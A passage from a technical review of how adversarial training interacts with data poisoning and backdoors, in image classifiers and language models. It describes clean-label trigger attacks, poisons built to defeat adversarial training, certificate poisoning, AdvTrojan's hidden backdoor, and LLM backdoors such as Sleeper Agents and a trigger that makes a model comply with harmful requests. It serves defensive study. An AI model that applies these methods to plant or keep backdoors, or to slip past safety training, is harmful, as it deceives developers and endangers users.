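Peer reviewers accepted the measurements but doubted that "trade-off" was the right word for them. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the real finding was narrower, namely that robust networks rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class. One NeurIPS reviewer considered the causal evidence too weak because it rested on an example image. Another pointed out that 5% of CIFAR-10 is half of the target class, which few attackers could control.

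In the paper's own results, adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training raised backdoor success from 64.1% to 99.6%, while accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. The network became much easier to backdoor without becoming more robust, so robustness to evasion cannot be the whole cause of backdoor vulnerability.

### Larger budgets and bent images

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, replied that the result depends on which perturbations AT uses and how large they are. They put a 3-by-3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, again without changing labels. With the usual ℓ∞ perturbations, the backdoor's success rate rose with ε, reaching 100% at ε = 12. At ε = 16 the rate fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%, compared with about 95% after ordinary training.

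Weng and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 run at ε = 16 in their supplement, and the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time, so Gao and colleagues were not quite fair to conclude that the earlier study had ignored the size of the perturbation budget. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of poison. One study put the sticker on 2,500 of the 5,000 images in the target class, and the other put it on 250. The networks and trigger patterns also differed, so nobody has isolated the cause, but ε = 16 is clearly not a threshold above which adversarial training is safe.

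Changing the type of perturbation worked much better than increasing its size. In "spatial" AT, the inner attack moves pixels instead of changing their values, which bends the image slightly. At the smallest budget Gao and colleagues tested, this reduced the checkerboard backdoor's success rate to about 3% and kept clean accuracy at about 84%. They suggest that bending distorts the patch, so the network learns not to depend on it.

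For triggers that cover the whole image, the ranking reversed. The "blended" attack mixes a faint picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the entire photograph. With ε = 4, ℓ∞ AT cut its success from 98.5% to 4.6% and kept 87.2% clean accuracy, while spatial AT left success at around 80%. (A third kind of trigger, WaNet, warps the whole image smoothly, and every kind of AT in the study defeated it.)

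These results make sense if AT weakens a trigger only when the permitted perturbations can damage it. A patch is a large change to a few pixels, so an ℓ∞ attacker can barely change it, but bending the image can break it up. A blended cartoon is a weak signal spread over thousands of pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker can counteract it at every pixel at once, but slight bending leaves it largely intact.

The perturbations also have to be adversarial. Gao and colleagues trained networks with random bending or random noise and compared them with adversarially trained networks of similar clean accuracy. The patch trigger still succeeded 45.0% of the time after training with random bending, and the blended trigger succeeded 56.9% of the time after training with random noise.

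### Composite adversarial training and its cost

Because a defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation in what they call composite adversarial training. For each batch of images, the algorithm finds the most damaging way to bend them, then the most damaging pixel changes, and updates the network on the result. The limits on the perturbations were small, with ε = 2 for the pixel changes.

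On CIFAR-10, composite adversarial training (AT) reduced the average success rate of seven backdoor triggers from 97.2% to 2.4%, with none above 5.5%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell further, from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a network after training, preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.2%) but left backdoor success higher, at 7.8%. Unlike composite AT, it also requires a set of images known to be clean.

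The later journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested more triggers and found more limits. Composite AT reduced the success of a sinusoidal stripe pattern, but not to below 10% as it did for the other triggers on CIFAR-10. When the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data with a patch, composite AT lowered success considerably but did not eliminate the backdoor. The paper also found that replacing a tenth of the adversarial perturbation with random noise recovered one or two points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of protection.

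There is little evidence on whether adversarial training resists attackers who know it is being used. Gao and colleagues designed poison specifically for a network that trains with ℓ∞ adversarial training at ε = 8, and it succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the same method succeeded at most 48.7% of the time against ordinary training, where simple triggers almost always work, so its failure against adversarial training may reflect a weak attack.

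Both versions of the study measure clean accuracy and backdoor success but not accuracy under PGD, and an ε of 2 is a quarter of the usual budget. The experiments show that composite AT defends against backdoors, but they leave open how much protection against evasion remains.

### Triggers that adversarial training can expose

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a theoretical argument for when adversarial training should help against backdoors. They study attackers who add a watermark to some training examples and give them the wrong label. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with more input dimensions than the data use. If the ordinary data have no component in some direction, the attacker can use that direction as the watermark. The classifier can then respond to the watermark by putting weight on that direction, without changing its answer on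 any ordinary input.

The number of poisoned examples this attack needs depends on the complexity of the classifier and the success rate the attacker wants, not on the amount of clean data. The poisoned fraction can therefore become arbitrarily small as the dataset grows, much as the experiments on language models with about 250 poisoned documents suggest. Manoj and Blum generalise the idea as "memorization capacity", the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of models can label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly. If a learning problem has no memorization capacity, an attacker cannot plant a backdoor.

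AT can expose the watermark if it is small enough to lie in the permitted set N. Suppose the training set contains watermarked cats labelled as ships. A robust classifier must give the same answer for a training image under every permitted change, including removal of the watermark. If it labels the watermarked cat a ship, it must also label the plain cat a ship, which contradicts the correctly labelled cats. No classifier can robustly fit both sets of labels, so the training loss under attack stays high, which reveals the tampering. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers when the watermark is no larger than the margin, the distance between the clean data and the best decision boundary. They also show, under further assumptions, that if the training loss under attack is low, the trained classifier resists the backdoor.

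Experiments in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) follow this pattern. With 5% of the data poisoned, ordinary training produced a classifier that misclassified 1% of the training examples normally and all of them under attack, and the backdoor worked every time. With adversarial training, those error rates were 7% and 13%, and the backdoor never worked. When more of the data was poisoned, the training error under attack rose as high as 41%, a clear warning sign, while backdoor success stayed at or below 5%.

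The argument requires both a small trigger and a wrong label. The sticker attack of Weng and colleagues used a large trigger and correct labels, so the two sets of results are compatible. A correctly labelled ship is still a ship without the sticker, so adversarial training creates no contradiction. The sticker also lies far outside N, so the network could treat the plain and stickered images differently even if the labels were wrong.

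However, AT does not always remove a backdoor, even when the trigger is small. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. On three CIFAR-10 architectures, AT greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the backdoor's success. Results for other triggers of this kind are more encouraging. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tested several clean-label attacks against six kinds of defence, including AT with ε = 8, and found all the attacks fragile. But it adds that attacks can withstand these defences if the attacker accounts for them when making the trigger.

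### Removing a backdoor after training

Adversarial training also affects the defences that developers might add to it. Some of these are meant to detect poisoned images from unusual patterns in a network's internal activations. Weng and colleagues tested one such filter, spectral signatures, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with clean-label stickers. Of the images it removed, 50.1% were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the dataset, 10.6% at a rate of 1%, and 5.2% at a rate of 0.5%. Those figures are close to the shares of poisoned images in the target class (50%, 10% and 5%), so the filter did hardly better than removing images from that class at random.

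Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and then trains the network to ignore it, instead worked better on the adversarially trained network. For a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it reduced backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. In both tests, though, the ordinary network had dirty-label poison and the adversarially trained network had clean-label poison, so some of the difference may come from the labels rather than from adversarial training.

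Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found a reason why evasion attacks might help remove a backdoor. When they ran an untargeted evasion attack on a clean CIFAR-10 network, the errors were spread almost evenly over the classes. On a backdoored network, more than 40% of the perturbed images were classified as the backdoor's target class. The network's internal features for these images also resembled its features for images with the trigger. The backdoor had apparently created a shortcut to the target class, which the evasion attack exploited without using any information about the trigger.

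They support this with a theorem about linear classifiers. Let P be the trigger, ℓ the number of poisoned examples, K the number of classes and τ the margin on the clean data. If the attack's budget is small enough, the share of the perturbation's length that lies along P is at least

(√2 − 1)ℓ|P|² / √[(√2 − 1)²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + c)²], where c = √2·K/(e^τ + K)

However large ℓ and P become, the bound never exceeds about 0.38, so the perturbation and the trigger could still be 67.5 degrees apart. Niu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the two are very similar. The bound can still be far above chance, because a random direction among the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the trigger.

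Their method, Progressive Unified Defense, starts from a network that already has a backdoor and a small extra dataset that may itself contain poison. After an initial filter removes the most suspicious images, it repeats these steps:

1. Attack the network on the remaining images, and fine-tune it on the perturbed images with their original labels. Because many of these images resemble triggered ones, this breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.
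2. Fine-tune on the unperturbed images to recover clean accuracy.
3. Average the network's weights with those from earlier rounds, which gives a more stable version.
4. Compare the answers of this version with those of the original backdoored network. Images on which they disagree are probably poisoned, so remove them from the dataset.
5. Use the removed images to train the network to forget the trigger.

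As the backdoor disappears, the first step becomes ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the success rates of five backdoors from about 99% or more to at most 1.4%, with clean accuracy between 92.0% and 94.1%. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 76.1%, close to the 77.5% of ordinary adversarial training.

The attack behind the evasion figures was probably weak or had a small budget, because plain AT scored 77.5%, far above the roughly 50% that is normal at ε = 8 and above even the best RobustBench result. Niu and colleagues report a lower figure, 59.4% under PGD, for a network that began with a blended backdoor.

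This success is consistent with the trade-off. Weng and colleagues ran AT on the poisoned images, which taught the network the trigger. Progressive Unified Defense first removes most of the poison from the images and then runs AT, so the network has little left to learn the trigger from.

### Training on simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, keep the min-max structure of AT but replace the simulated evasion attack with a simulated poisoning attack. They randomly split each batch into "poisons" and "targets", then use a few steps of a known poisoning method to alter the poisons so that training on them would make the network misclassify the targets. The network then trains on both groups with their correct labels and so learns to resist the poisons' influence.

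This worked well against targeted poisoning. One strong attack succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended CIFAR-10 network but in none of 20 trials against the defended one, even though the attacker knew the defence and trained a copy of it to prepare the poison. In a second setting, where the developer retrained only the last layer, 10% of attacks succeeded against the new method, which had 88.6% clean accuracy. Only 5% succeeded against ordinary AT with ε = 8, but its accuracy was 77.8%. With 20 trials, the difference in protection is a single attack, so the gain in accuracy matters more. Two filters did better than either method in this setting, stopping every attack with over 91% accuracy.

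Patch triggers were harder to stop. Geiping and colleagues put a 4-by-4 patch on 5% of the training images, using either random noise or a Firefox logo. Searching for the worst patch during training hardly helped. Pasting in random pieces of other training images, which is the same as the common augmentation method CutMix, reduced the attack's success rate from 69.9% to 25.8% for the noise and from 79.7% to 25.6% for the logo, with almost no loss of accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened clean-label patches but gave poor protection against dirty-label ones. Neither study measured whether these networks resist evasion, so simulated poison is an alternative to AT against poisoning but not yet a joint defence.

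### Whether the conflict could be a general law

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study the question more abstractly in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They consider backdoors that a model's owner plants as a watermark, to prove later that somebody has copied the model. The owner sends queries that look like ordinary inputs. Anyone using the copied model gets many of them wrong, while an independently trained model would get most of them right. They define an adversarial defence as a model that either answers an attacker's queries with few errors or recognises them as suspicious.

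Głuch and colleagues' main theorem is that every classification task permits at least one of a watermark, a defence and a "transferable attack", meaning queries that look ordinary but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. They also construct tasks that permit both a defence against all attackers and a watermark that is secure against fast ones. A task can therefore allow strong defences and persistent backdoors at once. These results concern which strategies exist for a task, not what AT does to a particular network, so they have no bearing on the measured success rates.

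### Adversarial training in language models

For a language model, AT usually means searching for prompts that produce harmful output and training the model to respond to them harmlessly. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. AT did not remove the backdoor, and Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that AT could even strengthen it.

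Adversarial training can teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The search for adversarial prompts finds ones that lack the real trigger but still set off the harmful behaviour. Training can lower the loss on these prompts by removing the behaviour, or by limiting it to prompts that contain the exact trigger. As long as the search never finds the real trigger, both solutions do equally well in training. The second makes the backdoor harder to detect, because prompts with similar triggers no longer reveal it.

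This failure differs from the one in image classifiers. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor first and then applied adversarial training on prompts without the trigger, so their result concerns removing backdoors, not planting them. It also looks like the opposite of what Progressive Unified Defense achieved when the backdoor also came first. The results may differ because small perturbations to images led directly to the backdoor's target class, while a search over possible prompts has no such direct route to an unknown trigger phrase.

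Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to avoid this problem by perturbing the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into a response. LAT solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the desired response and each δᵢ is a perturbation of limited length that PGD computes. The hope is that δ can put the model into the state that the trigger would have caused, without anyone having to find the trigger's wording.

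In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) chose δ to make the desired response as unlikely as possible, and used the method to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues chose δ to make a specific harmful response likely. They added this "targeted" version of latent adversarial training (LAT) to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour good responses over bad ones, and report that it removed backdoors much better than preference training alone. Adding LAT did lower the quality of ordinary responses to some extent. For one backdoor, the average quality score on prompts without the trigger was 3.08 with LAT and 3.56 without it, although both were above the original model's 2.64.

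They also tested LAT against jailbreaks, the closest equivalent of evasion. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful text despite its safety training. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt succeeded 19.7% of the time against the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training, and 0.9% after refusal training that also perturbed the input embeddings and the activations. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

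The evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues does not fully support their suggestion that LAT solves the Sleeper Agents problem. The defender still needs at least a rough idea of the harmful behaviour, and δ must be able to reach the state that the trigger causes. They also tested backdoors and jailbreaks in separate experiments, so their results do not show that one round of training protects a model against both. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) continues this work on evasion by studying how LAT changes a model's internal representation of refusal. It does not test whether a backdoor survives.

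### When the trade-off holds

The evidence for a trade-off is strong only when the trigger is a small, high-contrast patch on correctly labelled images and the network trains on those images with ℓ∞ AT. The usual budget of ε = 8 is well within the range that strengthens the backdoor, so developers who apply standard AT to photographs from unvetted sources face this problem. Raising the budget to 16 eliminated the problem when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but not when the attacker had poisoned 5%.

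Adversarial training can hardly strengthen dirty-label patch backdoors, because they already work almost perfectly after ordinary training. Against faint patterns over the whole image, ℓ∞ AT generally helps, but the perturbation budget it needs varies. Gao and colleagues needed only ε = 4 for a blended cartoon but ε = 12 for sinusoidal stripes, and the larger budget left clean accuracy at about 78%. Spatial AT stops patch backdoors but fails against both of these patterns. Developers who don't know the trigger must therefore train against several kinds of perturbation at once, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 13 points.

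## How corrupted training data weakens robustness at test time

Corrupted training data can make a model easier to fool with perturbed inputs, even if nobody plants a trigger and accuracy on clean inputs stays high. Wrong labels are the simplest example.

### Why a fitted wrong label is easy to exploit

Large networks can often fit every label in the training set, including the wrong ones, and still classify most new inputs correctly. This is possible because the model only has to be wrong in a tiny region around each mislabelled example, where few clean inputs land. But an evasion attacker can push any nearby input into that region.

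Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct label is always 0, and an attacker can move an input by up to ρ = 0.05. The training set has m = 1,000 examples, and each label is wrong with probability η = 0.01, so about ten examples have the label 1. A classifier can fit all the labels by outputting 1 only within an interval of width 0.00001 around each of those ten. It misclassifies about 0.01% of clean inputs.

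The attacker succeeds on every input within 0.05 of a mislabelled example. For an input away from the ends of the range, each training example has a probability of 2ρη = 0.001 of being both mislabelled and close enough. The probability that at least one example meets both conditions is

1 − (1 − 2ρη)^m = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Narrower error intervals would not reduce this figure, and more data with the same error rate would raise it, to over 99% with 5,000 examples. Deliberately chosen errors do more damage than random ones. Ten wrong labels at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would put every input within the attacker's reach.

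Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a general version. They assume two classes, one correct label for every input, and m independent training examples whose labels are each wrong with probability η. A classifier's adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker who can move a random input by up to ρ can get a wrong answer. Let C be any closed and bounded region of the input space, μ(C) the probability that an input falls in it, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

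m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)·η)) · log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4.

Two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so one mislabelled example makes every input of the same true class in that ball vulnerable to attack. Some balls may receive too few examples to contain a mislabelled one, but the well-filled balls still cover a good part of C, and with enough data each of them almost certainly contains a wrong label. The argument applies to any model that fits every training label, regardless of its type or training method.

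### How much the theorem explains

The theorem requires far more data than is usually needed to cause the harm. In the one-dimensional example, N is 20, so the theorem requires about 107,000 examples for a 95% chance of an adversarial risk of at least 25%. The direct calculation gave 63% with 1,000 examples.

In high dimensions the number of training examples required becomes impractical, because the number of balls grows exponentially with dimension. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need at least 10^784 images at ρ = 0.2, but in experiments label noise raises adversarial error with only 50,000. They also prove that no theorem this general can lower the requirement much. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, even 1.01^d noisy examples are so far apart that some classifier can fit them all and still have almost no adversarial risk.

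Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a more harmful way than necessary. A network's error region may be narrow among realistic images but wide just outside them, like a T whose stem touches the realistic images. An attacker could then reach the wide part by making an image slightly unrealistic. Paleka and Sanyal construct a two-dimensional problem in which classifiers with such error regions have a large adversarial risk after only about 1/η examples. They present it as an illustration, and nobody has proved that neural networks behave this way.

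The source of the wrong labels also matters, although in the theory random errors are nearly as harmful as chosen ones. If a poisoner can cause substantial adversarial risk, random flips at the same rate cause at least half as much, provided that the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the attacker can move inputs twice as far. Doubling the distance is a strong assumption, equivalent to raising ε from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10.

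Human labelling errors seem to harm robustness less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, and attacked the networks with PGD. They were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct labels, while random errors at the same rate did more harm. Annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to exploit. However, the networks were not adversarially trained, so even those trained on correct labels had little robustness to lose.

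The theorem applies only to models that fit the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments in which models given adversarial training (AT) did not memorise deliberately added label noise, which suggests that AT offers some protection against this kind of poisoning.

### Small changes to every training image

A poisoner can slightly alter every training image instead of changing labels. The corrupted fraction is then α = 1, but no pixel changes by more than, say, 8. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gave each CIFAR-10 class its own faint random pattern and added it to every training image in that class. After ordinary training on these images, a network classified 10.1% of clean test images correctly, no better than guessing, compared with 94.6% after training on the originals. The network had apparently learned to recognize the patterns instead of the objects.

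AT largely prevents this, for a simple reason. Let x be a clean image and x̂ its poisoned version, at most ε away. Then x is also at most ε away from x̂. If AT uses a budget of at least ε, the clean image is one of the perturbations it considers when it looks for the highest loss around x̂. It follows that

ℓ(θ, x, y) ≤ maximum over δ in N of ℓ(θ, x̂ + δ, y)

Averaging both sides over the distribution shows that the model's loss on clean data is at most its loss under attack on poisoned data. Adversarial training minimises this upper bound, which does not require knowing which images are poisoned or how.

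The argument requires correct labels and an adversarial training budget at least as large as the poison's changes, measured the same way. It therefore does not cover stickers like those of Weng and colleagues. The upper bound applies to the whole poisoned distribution, so a finite training set still adds statistical error. The bound is also useful only if training can make it small, which becomes harder as the budget grows.

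Experiments support the theory. Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10, including the class patterns. Ordinary training on the poisoned images gave 9.4% to 61.4% accuracy on clean test images. Adversarial training with ε = 8 gave 82.8% to 86.7%, close to the 85.2% it reached on clean training data. Adding random noise during training hardly helped against most of the poisons. Adversarial training often worked even with a budget smaller than the poison's, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for protection but not always necessary.

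### Poisons designed against adversarial training

A model can be accurate on clean images and still fail under attack. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploited this gap in the earlier guarantee. They changed each pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8, in ways that made the images easier to classify. Under adversarial training with the usual ε = 8, these changes raised accuracy on clean test images from 82.2% to 88.1% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 35.4%. Developers who checked only clean accuracy would think the data had improved.

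The poison works by strengthening faint features. Suppose a feature is +2 in photographs of ships and −2 in photographs of trucks, on the same scale as the pixel changes. The poisoner raises it to +10 for ships and lowers it to −10 for trucks in the training data. During adversarial training, an attacker with a budget of 8 can reduce a ship's value only to +2, which still indicates a ship, so the network keeps relying on the feature. At test time, the images are not poisoned, so a ship's value starts at +2 and the same attacker can reduce it to −6, which indicates a truck. A training budget of 10 would have been enough to erase the feature and teach the network to ignore it.

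Tao and colleagues prove this for a simple Gaussian model with one strong feature and many faint ones of size η (here a feature size, not a label error rate). In this model, the budget must be at least ε + η to stop the optimal linear classifier from relying on the faint features. For any data distribution, a budget of 2ε is enough to ensure robustness to perturbations of size ε, in the sense that the training objective is again an upper bound on the loss under those perturbations. The budget is 2ε because the changes made in training and at test time add up.

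In practice, a budget somewhat below 2ε worked best. With a budget of 14, AT on the poisoned images reached 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly more than AT with a budget of 8 had achieved on clean data. Clean accuracy was 80.0%, about two points below the clean-data baseline and eight points below the misleadingly high figure for the poisoned network. The larger budget recovered the lost robustness with only a modest loss of clean accuracy, but developers would have to suspect the poisoning and find a suitable budget by trial and error.

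A stronger poison made recovery much harder. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) used changes of up to 32 per pixel to push every image in a class towards the same wrong class. For example, a photograph of a cat might acquire deer features strong enough to survive adversarial training but keep the label "cat". The network then learns to treat deer features as evidence of a cat, so it fails on clean photographs of either animal.

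The original attack size of 32 is four times the usual AT budget, so this result does not contradict the 2021 theorem. Wang and colleagues also trained networks with larger budgets, and always tested them on CIFAR-10 with a twenty-step PGD attack at ε = 8:

| AT budget | Clean accuracy, clean training data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Accuracy under PGD, clean training data | Accuracy under PGD, poisoned data |
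| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.1% | 56.5% | 51.7% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 67.9% | 67.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 27.8% |

Doubling the budget to 16 recovered most of the robustness, but clean accuracy was almost 18 points below what AT normally achieves on clean data. A budget of 32 meets the condition for protecting clean accuracy, and the poison made little difference, but the network misclassified roughly two-thirds of inputs. A guarantee against test-time perturbations of 8 would require a budget of 40, by the same addition of distances. The theorem still holds at budgets this large but has little practical value.

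Both poisons are also much less effective when the attacker does not control all the data. When 20% of the images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 37.9% with the stronger poison, up from 0.6% when all of them were poisoned. With the poison that strengthened faint features, it was 43.7%, compared with 50.6% on entirely clean data. In both cases, the network did better with the poisoned images included than it would have with the clean 20% alone. These attacks are therefore most realistic when one party controls the whole dataset, such as a company that releases data but wants to stop competitors from training robust models on it.

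### Poisoning a certificate

Poison can also weaken robustness that developers have proved mathematically. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. If the network chooses the leading class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed answer cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

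r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length r is the certified radius.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, set out to shrink this radius for one class. They altered training photographs of ships in CIFAR-10 by up to about 8 per pixel and left the labels correct. They then trained networks with three methods intended for smoothing. The simplest adds random noise to the training images, MACER directly maximises the certified radius, and SmoothAdv applies AT to the smoothed classifier. The results for clean test images of ships, with σ = 0.25, were:

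| Training method | Average radius before | Average radius after | Certified accuracy before | Certified accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero. An older poison designed for ordinary training had done much less damage to all three methods than to ordinary training, so the attacker needed to target certified training. But the new poison also worked against methods other than the one it was designed for.

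A one-dimensional linear classifier shows how the attack works. Suppose ships lie to the left of trucks on a line, in equal numbers, and the developers fit the classifier by least squares. The boundary then lies halfway between the average ship and the average truck, and an image's certified radius is its distance from the boundary. If the poisoner moves every training ship left by ε, the boundary moves left by ε/2. Clean ships at test time have not moved, so each loses ε/2 of its radius. If the poisoner moves only a fraction α of the training ships, the loss is αε/2.

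Even after poisoning, each certificate correctly gives how far an attacker can move an image without changing the model's answer. But a method that certifies large radii after training on clean data may certify very small ones after training on poisoned data, and developers can measure this drop only if they have clean images to test on.

### A backdoor that looks like robustness

An attacker who combines a backdoor with adversarial examples can plant a weakness that neither evasion tests nor backdoor tests detect. Liu, Khalil and colleagues call their version AdvTrojan in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*. On images without the trigger, the infected network behaves like an adversarially trained one, even under attack. When the trigger is present, it behaves like an ordinary network and still classifies the image correctly,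 but adding a small perturbation makes it misclassify the image.

The attacker therefore needs both the trigger and the perturbation. The network appears robust in an evasion test that omits the trigger. The trigger alone doesn't change the network's answer, so a backdoor detector that searches for triggers strong enough to change it by themselves will miss this one. Liu and colleagues report success rates close to 100% in most of their experiments, against both existing defences and one they designed for this attack.

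AdvTrojan's training procedure combines normal adversarial training with triggered examples that teach the network to copy an ordinary network's mistakes. The network copies full sets of class scores, which an attacker could not easily insert into a dataset with one label per image. AdvTrojan is therefore a more plausible threat when developers download a trained model, or when several parties train one together, than when developers only collect photographs from the web.

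### Poisoned language models and the effect of clean data

A backdoor can make a language model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuning on poisoned data made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, while it still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data, as in the paper's pretraining experiments.

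The pretraining experiments used a less dangerous backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish. In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, while 100 were too few at every model size. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data.

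The evidence is mixed on how model size affects whether poisoning survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors from pretraining can survive clean post-training, and more so in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for poison that shifts a model's preferences on ordinary prompts. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the shift in a 65-million-parameter model but less than 15% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that clean examples can correct a preference that shows up on ordinary prompts, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

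Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the uninstructed model had written for other users. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the copy answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

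With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and it disappeared when all were poisoned. Extra training steps on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect.

To poison an image classifier's training data, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch almost always fooled the network on new digits from 0 to 4, but it made the network read only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5%, so the clean data spread the backdoor to digits the attacker never poisoned.

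A simple regression model offers an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. The model attributes German mostly to the task, because that requires a smaller change to its parameters. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. On ordinary prompts with the trigger, the share of the behaviour that the model learns is

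L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how difficult it is for the model to learn to associate the behaviour with the task and the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 when training uses only 5,000 poisoned examples. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76.

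The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help the attacker, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to zero. However, the formula does not explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples can plant the backdoor without clean data, as happened with a second language model.

The effect can also involve harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that explicitly asked for it. Given that prompt again after training, the model produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, slightly more than the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were normal, the rate under the same prompt rose to 15.7%, but it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. A safety test on the cheating examples alone would have missed most of this effect.

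In the image experiments, a modest share of clean data restored robustness, but those poisons were meant to damage the model on ordinary inputs, where clean examples directly contradict them. A backdoor only needs to work when the trigger is present, and clean examples without the trigger can help the model learn that distinction. Adding trusted data is therefore a sensible response to general damage but an unreliable one to backdoors. The evidence that clean data can strengthen backdoors comes from small models, and mostly from fine-tuning a limited set of added parameters, so it is unknown how much this matters for large models.

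### What it costs to limit a poison's influence

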